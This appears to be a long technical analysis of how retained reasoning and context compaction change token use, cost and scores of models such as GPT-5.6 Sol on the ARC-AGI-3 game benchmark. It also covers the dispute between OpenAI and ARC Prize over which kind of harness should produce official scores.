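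### Short notes lead to short reasoning

Compaction may also reduce output because language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them, so a concise history may lead to concise reasoning. Hristov tested this with open models, whose reasoning researchers can read and edit.

In each test, a model worked through three steps of a planning task, such as choosing a rescue plan within limits on cost and risk. At each step, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the model's reasoning as a shorter note, in one case cutting 152 words to 41. It wrote the note before the result of the model's latest request arrived, so the note couldn't include anything the model learned later. The model then continued from the original history and, separately, from the shortened one. The two histories differed only in the old reasoning, and nobody told the model to be brief.

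Hristov ran 12 tasks on each of six routes (combinations of a model and a provider), which produced 72 histories. Hristov excluded 14 that failed checks on the model's actions or on the accuracy of the rewrite. Three continuations from each of the other 58 gave 174 pairs. Token counts could be compared fairly in 172 of these, which had the same number of turns on both sides.

With the shortened history, the model's reasoning was shorter in 151 of the 172 pairs, longer in 20 and the same length in one. The median reduction ranged from 20.2% for GLM 5.1 to 50.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Task success was nearly the same, at 165 of 174 with the original histories and 166 with the shortened ones.

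The saving also grew in later turns. In the two routes that Hristov tested first, total reasoning fell by 8.8% on the first turn after the rewrite and by 56.1% on the third. One likely reason is that each short piece of reasoning joins the history and becomes another example for the model to follow.

To check whether any rewording would have the same effect, Hristov also tried paraphrases of about the original length. The median change in later reasoning was only 0.7%. But successes fell from 68 to 59 out of 69, so the paraphrases must have damaged the histories, and the comparison can't prove that length was the cause.

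Shorter reasoning can also mean less checking. In a separate test on programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash checked its solution at length before submitting it in 11 of 18 successful runs with the original history, and in none with the shortened one. Its median reasoning on the last turn fell from 489 tokens to 12. The runs with less checking still succeeded, but Hristov had selected runs partly for their success. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that checks less might write less and waste more moves.

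Hristov's baseline kept all of the model's reasoning, while Sol's old harness kept none. Hristov's result is therefore most comparable to the second of OpenAI's two changes, in which compaction shortened a history that already contained reasoning. It suggests that this second change alone could reduce output by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's compaction also condenses the grids and moves, which Hristov did not condense.

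### What the savings cost

The new settings also add costs. OpenAI bills private reasoning as output when the model writes it. If the harness retains the reasoning, the developer pays for it again as input on every later move. Passing the previous response ID does not avoid this, because OpenAI bills all the earlier input in the chain at every step, according to its developer guide *conversation state*.

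Caching makes this much cheaper. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the calculations it has already done for that text. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for reused tokens and 1.25 times the ordinary price for tokens it saves to the cache. The cost of a game is then

$$C = p_{\text{in}}\,U + p_{\text{write}}\,W + p_{\text{read}}\,R + p_{\text{out}}\,O$$

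where $U$ is the number of input tokens at the ordinary price, $W$ the number saved to the cache, $R$ the number reused from it and $O$ the number of output tokens, including any that the model writes during compaction. Each $p$ is the price per token.

Reuse stops at the first difference between the two prompts. Compaction rewrites the history, so it loses most of the cache, and OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists it among the causes of missed reuse. But compaction happens only once every few dozen moves. Rolling truncation is worse because, once the window is full, every prompt begins differently and the server has to process nearly all of it again.

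### A worked example

*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists Sol's regular prices per million tokens as $5 for input, $0.50 for reused input and $30 for output. Saving input to the cache costs $6.25. OpenAI charged these prices when it published its result in July. It later ran a promotion that it scheduled to end on 30 November 2026, so the regular prices should apply again now.

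The example rests on these assumptions:

- Sol makes 100 moves in each harness, and each move adds one frame of 4,100 tokens.
- It writes 11,400 tokens per move in the old harness and 1,900 in the new one. The sixfold difference is an assumption here, not a result.
- In both cases, 100 of these tokens are the visible reply. The old harness keeps only the reply, and the new one keeps everything.
- Both windows hold 175,000 tokens.
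- Each compaction writes 5,900 tokens and keeps the newest frame, so the context restarts at 10,000 tokens. OpenAI bills the compaction like any other request.
- The cache works whenever it can. After truncation begins, the old harness pays the ordinary input price.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 0 | 3 |
| Output tokens | 1,140,000 | 207,700 |
| Input tokens | 13.8 million | 9.0 million |
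| Input tokens reused from the cache | 3.4 million | 8.3 million |
| Cost of output | $34 | $6 |
| Cost of input | $54 | $8 |
| Total cost | $88 | $14 |

With the same number of moves, output falls by a factor of 5.5 instead of 6, because the three compactions also produce output tokens. Input falls by only about a third. The total cost falls by a factor of about six, largely because of caching. Without caching in either harness, the new harness would only halve the cost, from $103 to $51. At the list prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer model, the same tokens would cost about $32 in the old harness and $4.50 in the new one.

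In this example, caching the retained reasoning and rereading it costs a little over $2, while the shorter output saves $28. Reasoning tokens cost $30 per million to write again, compared with $6.25 to cache and $0.50 for each rereading. Sol could therefore reread a token 47 times before keeping it cost more than writing it again once. In the example, compaction replaces the reasoning after at most 28 rereadings.

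Each compaction also pays for itself in three moves. It costs about 24 cents more than keeping the full history, for writing the summary and saving the new context to the cache. It then saves about 8 cents on every move because Sol rereads about 168,000 fewer tokens.

Sol's context window holds 1.05 million tokens, enough for about 175 moves in this example, so compaction at 175,000 tokens wasn't strictly necessary. But OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 50% more for output on any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to the model's reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

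Assuming an equal number of moves favours the new harness if better play leads to longer games. That may be one reason the bill for GPT-6 Astra fell by only about a third when ARC Prize switched on the same two settings.

Hristov found that compaction can also cost more than it saves when a model rewrites too often or uses each rewrite too little. In the planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites for the first two routes cost $0.339, while all the continuations from them cost $0.096. Hristov also had four models fix bugs in 50 programming tasks, with either a cheaper compressor or the model itself shortening its reasoning. Spending fell in six of the eight combinations. The changes ranged from a 46.5% decrease to a 9.4% increase, and the number of tasks solved never changed by more than three.

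The cheapest combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash shortening its own reasoning, was also one of the slowest. The shortening reduced cost by 46.5% but increased total request time by 73.3%, because the model reasoned at length about how to write each short note.

### When keeping old reasoning pays for itself

Wisznia and colleagues studied the same trade-off, but measured computation instead of prices. They divide the effect of any change in the history into two parts. The mechanical part is how much the computation would change if the model still wrote exactly the same text. The behavioural part is how much it changes because the model writes something different.

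For the mechanical part, they derive how long a piece of reasoning is worth keeping. Keeping it costs a little for every later token, because the model has to look back at it. Removing it has a one-off cost, because the model's reply now follows different text and the server has to process the reply again. The two costs are equal after

$$L^* = \frac{a}{r}\left(P^* + H + \frac{a+1}{2}\right)$$

further tokens, where $r$ is the length of the reasoning, $a$ the length of the reply after it and $H$ the length of the history before it. $P^*$ is the context length at which looking back costs as much as the rest of the processing for a token, about 124,000 for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The formula assumes that the server can reuse its work on text the model wrote.

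If a model with 20,000 tokens of history reasons for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 4,000-token command, the reasoning is worth keeping for about the next 290,000 tokens. If it writes a 7-token reply instead, the reasoning is worth keeping for only about 500 tokens, less than one ARC-AGI-3 frame. Replies in these games are usually short. With the lengths from the worked example, 100,000 tokens of history and Qwen's value for $P^*$, Sol's reasoning would be worth keeping for about 12,000 tokens, or two moves. After that, it is worth keeping only if it changes what Sol writes.

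To measure this behavioural part, Wisznia and colleagues let agents begin a task and then continue from the same point with and without their earlier reasoning. On ScienceWorld, where losing the reasoning had no clear effect on the Qwen3 models' success, the models used between 1.18 and 1.94 times as much computation without it. For Qwen3-8B the ratio was 1.74. The researchers then took the text Qwen3-8B had written with its reasoning in view and recalculated the computation as if the server had dropped that reasoning. The total changed by less than 2%. Almost all of the increase therefore came from the model writing different text, which required more computation, once its reasoning was gone. This is good evidence for the mechanism OpenAI describes.

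Keeping the reasoning doesn't always save computation, though. On HotpotQA, agents did worse without their reasoning but used only 0.70 to 0.92 times as much computation, with margins of error that extend to equal computation. The saving also depends on how much earlier work the server can reuse. For the same Qwen3-8B runs on ScienceWorld, the ratio of 1.74 falls to 1.02 if the server can reuse only its work on prompts, and to 0.34 if it can't reuse anything. With no reuse, discarding the reasoning would take much less computation even though it makes the model write more.

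The paper also tested a harness that shortened the visible history before every call, much as ARC Prize's original harness did. With reasoning discarded, this used 45.3% more computation than keeping the full history on ScienceWorld and 31.0% more on HotpotQA. Most of the increase came from processing the same text again. Changes in what the agents wrote added 9.7 points on ScienceWorld and saved 5.1 on HotpotQA. In these short tasks, processing the input took much more computation with truncation, but the output changed little.

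The results on compaction itself are less informative. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Plus a series of tasks in one continuous history and compared automatic summaries with a method in which the model edits the history itself. Editing cost between 0.62 and 1.79 times as much as summarizing, and the cheaper method varied between groups of tasks. Each combination ran only once per series, so chance could explain the reversals. Every condition shortened the history in some way, so the experiment can't show how much compaction saves.

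### How much of the sixfold fall this explains

Both studies support OpenAI's account of why output fell, but neither found an effect nearly as large.

| Study | Change | What fell | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning retained and compaction on | Output tokens | about 6 |
| Wisznia and colleagues, ScienceWorld, Qwen3 | Reasoning retained | Computation | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Hristov | Retained reasoning shortened | Later reasoning tokens | 1.3 to 2.0 |

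Multiplying the two largest effects gives a factor of just under four. This is only a rough guide, since the studies used different models and measured different things. The remaining factor of about 1.5 could have come from fewer moves or from an unusually large effect on Sol.

The effect is probably larger in ARC-AGI-3. The ScienceWorld agents stopped after 30 calls and, like the agents in the file-moving task, could consult the full record. Sol also ran at its highest reasoning effort, so there was more repeated work to avoid. The savings Hristov found grew within just three turns, though nobody has measured whether they would keep growing over a long game.

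Retained reasoning probably explains more of the fall in tokens than of the rise in score. It can shorten Sol's thinking on almost every move, while compaction mainly keeps that saving from shrinking as the game gets longer. In the ScienceWorld and HotpotQA experiments, too, dropping old turns changed how much the model read far more than how much it wrote. Compaction could still have contributed a lot if it prevented many long stalls. Checking this would require the number of moves and the output per move for each of Sol's games.

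## When does compaction lose what the player needs?

In the cost example, each compaction recoups its cost within three moves, but only if the summary contains what the player will need later. Otherwise, the player has to use moves to rediscover it.

A summary can leave out a rule, record a guess as a fact, or replace an exact position with a vague one. "Near the lower left" is little help in a game where the player must click an exact cell. Each compaction starts from the result of the last, so a mistake can carry over and lead to others.

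Losing a record of positions often matters least, because the newest frame shows where everything is now. It matters more when the game hides part of the board, as the last level of ls20 does. A player who loses a rule has to work it out again, because no single frame shows it.

### One rule through two compactions

In an invented game, stepping on a yellow tile opens a gate. The gate stays open for as many moves as there are dots along the top of the screen. Level 1 has eight dots and level 2 has five. If each turn again adds 5,000 tokens, compaction happens on turns 35 and 68.

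| Point in the game | What the context contains about the gate |
|---|---|
| Turn 34, level 1 | Frames from turns 12 and 24, when the gate opened for eight moves, and a remark that the eight dots might matter |
| After the compaction on turn 35 | "The yellow tile opens the gate for 8 moves." |
| Turn 50, level 2 | The same sentence, and new frames in which the gate closes after five moves, just as the player bumps into a wall |
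| After the compaction on turn 68 | "Confirmed: the yellow tile opens the gate for 8 moves. Touching a wall closes it early. Next: find a route that avoids walls." |

The first summary is correct for level 1 and omits only the remark about the dots. Without that remark, the player blames the wall when the gate closes early on level 2. The second summary states this explanation as a rule and adds a plan based on it. If level 3 has twelve dots, the player has plenty of time but takes a detour around the walls anyway. If the baseline is 50 moves, ten extra moves would reduce the level score to (50/60)², or 69%.

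On turn 50, the player would have been better off with rolling truncation than with compaction. The player would still have seen turns 16 to 50, including the gate's second opening on level 1, and could have compared the eight dots there with the five on level 2. By turn 68, truncation would have removed those frames too.

### Guesses that become facts

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) measured how often summaries contain statements without a source, like the rule about walls. Min and Chen used the summariser from OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps for messages, payments and similar chores. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, carried out the tasks and wrote the summaries. A separate model then judged an entry unsupported if it contained no information from the apps' output or the previous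 summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

Almost all the exact values had a source, but most of the plans did not. The share of pending requests without a source is inflated because the user's instruction doesn't count as a source, and OpenClaw always puts that instruction first in a section that averages only two entries. The judge also tends to miss sources, so all the shares of entries without a source are upper limits.

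Summaries contain plans because developers ask for them. In 21 of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from agent systems, developers ask for decisions or next steps. The collection doesn't include the prompt for OpenAI's server-side compaction, because OpenAI hasn't published it. But OpenAI does ask for next steps in the prompt for the open-source command-line version of Codex.

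Unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%), but after compaction the model can't tell which entries came from the apps and which were guesses. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the model deleted the line instead of changing the answer to no. The model made this mistake in two of three runs. In the third, it had the same entry but still got the task right.

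Min and Chen used language models to trace 35 failed runs back to the action responsible. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The apps' output supported only 4 of these entries and contradicted 3, while the other 22 had no support. Nine of the failures came from variants of a single task. The habit log also shows that a bad entry makes a mistake more likely but not certain.

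Deleting the unsupported entries tests more directly how much harm they do. The next table gives Luna's results on another 168 AppWorld tasks, with three runs of each. Compaction started at about 4,000 tokens of history so that it would happen during these fairly short tasks.

| History available to the model | Tasks solved | Solved in all three runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.1% | 78.6% | 12.1 |
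| Newest turns only | 53.2% | 45.2% | 30.0 |
| Summary | 76.8% | 64.3% | 18.6 |
| Summary without unsupported entries | 82.1% | 73.2% | 17.9 |

Summarising lowered performance by 7.3 points compared with keeping the full history, and deleting the unsupported entries recovered 5.3 of those points. Min and Chen also tried a second model and a second set of tasks. In all four combinations of model and task set, deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks solved in every run by 2.1 to 8.9 points, although average success fell by one point in one combination.

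The table also compares compaction with truncation on a model from Sol's family. Summaries raised the success rate by 23.6 points and cut the number of steps by more than a third. The model still took about 50% more steps with summaries than with the full history, and steps like these would be moves in ARC-AGI-3. Part of the advantage over truncation may come from having more text, since the longest input in a task was about a third longer with summaries.

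Pruning might work less well in a game. The judge counts facts about how the environment behaves as sourced information, so it would probably keep a tested rule. But no frame states the aim of an ARC-AGI-3 game, so the judge might well delete a good guess about it. A player needs such guesses, preferably labeled as guesses.

### Sol as the author of summaries

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Sol and eleven other models condense an agent's history. It used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web-research questions, 96 software bugs and 25 office tasks. For each task, it stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and the model under test condensed the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed only as many actions as the original run had taken from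 that point.

With Sol's summaries, the agent finished 59.5% of the tasks, give or take about 6.5 points. Sol came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5 in first with 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Sol scored 76.0% on the software bugs, 51.9% on the research questions and 20.0% (five tasks) on the office work.

These numbers probably overstate the harm from compaction. More than 90% of the failed runs used up their actions, but the three original attempts weren't held to that limit, so some runs might have exceeded it even with the full history. Sol also wrote its summaries as ordinary text from a short general prompt, and for most of the tasks another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to work from them. In OpenAI's harness, Sol continues from the kind of compacted history that OpenAI trains it to use. The results are more useful for showing which kinds of information a summary needs to include.

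| Task, and how far the run had got | Sol's summary | Average of all 12 models | No history at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 25% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 26.9% |
| Research, 50% | 50.0% | 42.6% | 15.4% |
| Research, 75% | 44.4% | 34.6% | 7.4% |
| Software, 25% | 63.6% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Software, 50% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Software, 75% | 90.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

An agent that had lost its whole history could still fix most of the bugs, because its earlier edits were in the files. In the research tasks, the findings existed only in the history, so the further the agent had got, the more it would lose. ARC-AGI-3 is more like the research tasks. The board preserves the player's progress on the current level, but the player's knowledge of the rules is only in its history, and later levels require more of that knowledge.

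Chen and colleagues also examined what the summaries lost. For each task, Sol listed the information needed to continue, 28 items on average, and checked the summaries from all twelve models against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

Omissions and distortions seem to cause different problems. Failed runs repeated finished work more often, by 18.2 percentage points, when the summary had an important omission. Summaries that presented an open question as settled were more common in runs that failed early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%). In a game, repeating work would waste moves, and false certainty could leave the player stuck on a level. These are only correlations among failed runs, and a hard task could cause both a bad summary and a bad run.

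A summary can also be more useful than the history it replaces. In one research task, the agent had searched for 145 rounds and accumulated about 700,000 characters of text without finding an answer. A search result in round 22 pointed to the right article, but the agent never opened it. While summarizing the history, Sol picked out that result and noted that it still needed confirmation. The agent then confirmed it in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run. Another model's summary of the same history included a false clue from a spam page. Reviewing the history this way might help a player like GPT-5.5, which never combined its observations into one theory, in addition to freeing space.

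### Do the losses add up?

A 425-turn game might include twelve compactions. If each preserved 69.1% of the important information, and the losses were independent, 48% would remain after two compactions and about 1% after twelve.

That is too pessimistic, because the losses aren't independent. Information that survives one compaction is more likely to survive the next. In the AppWorld summaries, 22.6% of supported decisions and to-dos were still there one summary later, 14.4% after two and 10.1% after three. So an entry that had survived one rewrite had about a two-in-three chance of surviving the next. Many of the other entries were rightly dropped, such as finished to-dos, and an entry also counted as gone if the summariser reworded it heavily. A player can also relearn a lost rule, though this takes some moves.

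False guesses seem to disappear at least as quickly. Of the unsupported decisions and to-dos, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% three summaries later. But the summariser kept adding new ones, so every summary, early or late, contained about four. This suggests that the invented rule about walls would probably not last a whole game, but that another false guess would replace it.

The judge's check becomes more lenient over time because the previous summary counts as a source. A false rule that survives one compaction can then be marked as supported. This may partly explain why the unsupported share of decisions and to-dos fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 29.6% in the third and later ones.

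### Length and luck

A model may also write too short a summary. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise histories made up of documents and long conversations. As the history grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015. It went from 48% of the history's length to 3%.

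A 3,015-token summary is shorter than a single ARC-AGI-3 frame, so it can't reproduce even one board cell by cell. It does have plenty of room for rules, because a sentence such as "the third action rotates the container" takes about ten tokens.

Some of Cim and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the prompt affects the length of the summary, although they conclude that it hardly does. With a history of 96,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B's summary was 0.8% as long as the history when the prompt requested a concise summary and 4.2% as long when it requested a very detailed one.

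The summaries also varied from one attempt to the next. When each model summarised the same history ten times, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% to 34% of the average for histories of 4,000 tokens, and 43% to 172% for histories of 96,000 tokens. The contents also became less similar as the histories got longer. Two players with identical histories could therefore have different rules in their summaries after the first compaction.

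Summarising the history in separate blocks preserved more text, and the models then answered more questions about it correctly. Jiang and colleagues' short summaries showed that more text isn't always necessary. The four models here are also older and weaker than Sol, and the Fetch Rewards test suggested that OpenAI's method may keep far more text.

### A complete record the model can search

A summary can leave out more if the model can look up what is missing. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on the 25 public games. Its harness logs every action, every resulting board and the model's own short plans in a text file, which the model searches with text commands or its own Python programs. The baseline was the same coding agent without the log. It saw the current board in its prompt and could still run Python and save its own notes.

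With GPT-5.5, the agent averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, over five runs of each game with a limit of 500 actions. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points. GPT-5.5 played in Codex, which compacts long conversations, so 24.0% is roughly what the agent scored with compaction, notes and Python but no exact record.

The best evidence that compaction was losing something comes from tests that triggered it more often. Fox and colleagues lowered Codex's compaction limit in steps from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. Without the log, the score fell at each step. With the log, it was 44.3%, slightly above the original 41.2% but within the normal variation between runs. They repeated the test with the model Kimi K3 in a simpler agent program, reducing the limit from a million tokens to 100,000. The score changed by at most 0.3 points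 with the log and fell by more than five points without it. They ran each lower limit only once, but both models showed the same pattern.

In another version, the log contained only the last 25 actions. The model did better with the complete log, and the advantage grew when Fox and colleagues counted the best of several attempts at each game. The older turns therefore contained information the model could still use.

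How much the log helped depended on the game. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It wrote a program that simulated the game and found routes of more than 50 moves. In sb26 and cd82, it did well with or without the log, because the board shows most of what the player needs to know. OpenAI's video of Sol's improvement uses cd82, which may not be typical of the games that depend most on a long memory.

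Fox and colleagues also report that their agent used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than the strongest rival harnesses. Billed tokens are weighted by price. With GPT-5.5, an output token counts six times as much as a fresh input token, and a reused input token counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. The rivals scored slightly higher. One reached 45.1% with GPT-5.5. With Fable 5, counting the better of two attempts, Zeng and colleagues' harness reached 84.4% and Fox and colleagues' agent reached 82.1%. Both rivals use an elaborate procedure in which the model builds and tests a simulator of each game, so the saving is relative to those procedures and doesn't show that a log is cheaper than compaction.

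In a separate measurement, Codex compacted at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. The agent with the log then read about half as much input per game, but its output rose from about 0.2 million tokens to 0.4 million. The server could also reuse less of the input, so the bill hardly changed.

### Prose notes and programs

The form of the memory matters as well as its length. Wu and colleagues began with an agent that kept its memory in prose and repeatedly condensed it, from 2,416 entries to 106. The agent had guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited. It filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as true from then on.

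Their later agents used the full log from Fox and colleagues' harness and recorded much of what they learned as Python programs. Without making a new move, an agent can run such a program on the recorded moves and compare the predicted boards with the real ones. In the invented game, a program with an eight-move gate would predict level 2 wrongly, and the agent could check the rule about walls against every earlier bump.

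The later agents also kept prose notes, which they corrected only by adding to them. In the game wa30, one agent described the player's piece as two cells wide, then called this wrong, and 80 actions later went back to the original description. Both versions stayed in the file, 65 lines apart. The agent could work with these contradictions because it could check the log, which a model with only a summary can't do.

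Programs can preserve mistakes too. In m0r0, the direction of one control reverses between some levels. Three agents using Claude Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. Two then rewrote their programs so that the agent had to set the direction on each level, and they found the right one within a few moves on level 6. The third corrected the fixed value for level 5, carried it into level 6, and was wrong again. None of them could have caught the error in advance from the log, because the old value was correct on the level where they learned it.

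The prose agent was an earlier design, and the seven later runs used different models, prompts and limits, so this is not a controlled comparison between prose and programs. Wu and colleagues decline to rank the runs or to credit any single factor for the differences.

### A prize without summaries

According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs took first place in the competition's first milestone prize, which ran until 30 June, with an agent named The Duck. The agent kept the instructions and the recent history but deleted the oldest messages as the game went on. ARC Prize's original harness does much the same. The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough for the team to run itself.

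The Duck also had a live Python session in which the model could examine the board, run code and make moves. Values stored in such a session can remain available after the messages that created them are deleted, so the model doesn't necessarily lose everything it learned from those messages.

The agents in second and third place wrote no code and kept a written memory, which the runner-up refreshed about every ten steps. Their lower ranking is only weak evidence that deleting messages is better than summarising them, because they also used a different model, Gemma-4-31B, and chose their moves differently. Tufa Labs credits its gains to better base models and to combining images with text.

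### Is compaction necessary, or enough?

The Duck shows that an agent can do well without compaction, at least compared with other small models. The results with a full log are weaker evidence for this, because Codex was still compacting the conversation. The log made the quality of the summaries matter less, but the conversation still had to fit within its limit.

Compaction also doesn't seem to be enough for the best results. GPT-5.5 gained 17.2 points from the log even though it already had compaction, notes and Python. Sol also improved in Han and colleagues' experiment once it could retrieve old frames.

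The highest scores usually come from systems that combine memory with code, so they don't show how much the memory contributed. A model that can write programs can also measure the board, simulate moves and search for a route, all of which would help even a player with a perfect memory. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and credits the system as a whole. Strands Agents describes a run in which the same model searched a log, wrote its own scripts and scored 99.95%.

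Fox and colleagues' main comparison avoids part of this problem, because both agents could run Python. But they also found that the log is worth much more to a model with good tools:

| Tools for GPT-5.5 with the full log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Adding text search | 27.2% |
| Adding Python | 38.3% |
| Adding tools to write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent with every tool but no log scored 24.0%, and an agent that could only read the log did about as well. Storing the whole history would therefore not by itself guarantee a large gain. In both of OpenAI's settings, Sol had no searchable log and could not run code, so if a compaction dropped a rule, Sol had to infer it again from what remained or use moves to test it.

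## Which score should count as the model's?

On the same 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness, 38.3% in OpenAI's, and 99.0% in Han and colleagues' harness, which lets the model look up any earlier frame. After OpenAI published its result, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which kind of harness an official score should come from.

### ARC Prize's case for a minimal harness

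ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that it wants its official leaderboard to show the public how close models are to human-level general intelligence. By this it means the ability to handle problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. If someone writes a harness specifically for these games, the score partly measures that person's intelligence.

A developer can tune a harness to particular public games. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves. A developer can also tune a system to this type of game, for example by training it on thousands of imitation games or putting strategy advice in the prompt. That could raise the score even on unpublished games without making the model better at anything else.

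The foundation also hired researchers to write general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were close to all or nothing. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without it.

ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its example supports this only in part, because the harness failed on one game outside the three familiar ones but worked on another, tr87.

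Later evidence is mixed too. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* had models write their own harnesses, play five development games with them and revise the code twice. The 27 resulting series of harnesses scored from zero to nearly full marks, and gains were larger on the development games than on games the models had not practised on. But Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on the fully private games, according to the technology site Paktechstan's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. So a purpose-built system can do well on games its builders have never seen, but ARC Prize's main objection still applies, because the score includes what the builders knew about the benchmark.

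For the official leaderboard, the foundation therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It compared this to testing a person who walks into its test centre knowing nothing about the games.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argued that even a plain harness affects the score, because it determines what the model sees on each move. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's reasoning and its oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official score measured Sol under conditions that users of those products don't normally encounter. Bigio and Sanders add that OpenAI had previously investigated surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark and found that a generic harness was dropping reasoning messages. They recommend that anyone comparing models use the Responses API with retained reasoning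 and compaction turned on, instead of OpenAI's older Chat Completions API.

OpenAI benefits from this advice, but the advice fits ARC Prize's own criteria quite well. In its technical report on the benchmark, the foundation said it would test models "served behind a general-purpose API", and accepted that a company might use its own tools behind that API, where nobody else can see them. It also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move behind the API. Its example was chain-of-thought, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The technique began outside OpenAI as a wrapper around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. Compaction has similarly gone from a command that Codex users typed to a service on OpenAI's servers.

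The comparison with people also favours OpenAI. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for humans and AI. The human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. They had no scratch pad, as ARC Prize points out in its report on GPT-6 Astra. A model in the original harness could write notes but lost its earlier reasoning. Retaining the reasoning makes the two tests more alike, although a model that can reread its reasoning word for word has a better memory than any person.

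ARC Prize can reply that a generally intelligent player would notice what it was losing and take better notes. Astra did take good notes, and the foundation still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. That is a fair requirement for an AGI, but a low score alone doesn't show whether a model couldn't understand the games or didn't realise how much it needed to write down.

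A shared harness also handicaps some models more than others. When Li, Jia and colleagues deleted eight open models' old reasoning, one model's score fell by 51.3 points and several improved slightly. A shared harness can therefore favour a model only because its training relied less on what the harness removes.

### Chollet's rule

In reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format", The Decoder reports. He accepts general API settings if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its API users. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In the quoted remarks, Chollet accepts the kind of test OpenAI had run, but he doesn't quite concede a disadvantage.

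Retained reasoning and compaction both seem to pass. OpenAI was offering compaction to developers by December 2025, before the full benchmark came out in March 2026, and uses it for coding and other long tasks. The replay harness clearly fails. So does Han and colleagues' harness, because they designed its frame store and pixel look-up for these games.

Fox and colleagues' searchable log is harder to classify because they built it for ARC-AGI-3, although many kinds of agent could use a complete record of their actions. ARC Prize tested Astra with the log and let the model run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and keeps them separate from its main scores.

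Chollet's wording about the format is best read as barring a harness from containing advice about how to win. It can't be taken quite literally, because any harness must be built to present a frame and send back a legal action.

Outsiders can easily check whether a setting is available to all users, but why the provider developed it is much harder to establish. OpenAI encrypts its compaction items and can change how they work, so an outsider could not tell if it had tuned the summaries for grid games. As a partial safeguard, ARC Prize selects commercial APIs that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers has to build for general use. This makes a feature that helps only with ARC-AGI-3 less likely, but a company could still adjust a general feature with the benchmark in mind.

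### Are the providers on equal terms?

Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each provider uses different settings. One company's API might condense old text, another's might only delete it, and a third's might return no private reasoning. The scores would then compare whole services rather than just models. Chollet considers this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. He said the foundation had repeatedly discussed with OpenAI how to test its models, "especially with regard to compaction".

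The Decoder also reported a more specific dispute about the July scores, over whether ARC Prize had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If Claude Opus 5 kept its reasoning between moves and Sol did not, comparing Opus 5's 30.2% with Sol's 7.8% would be unfair even by ARC Prize's own standard. If neither kept it, ARC Prize treated the two models alike, though the loss might still have hurt one more than the other.

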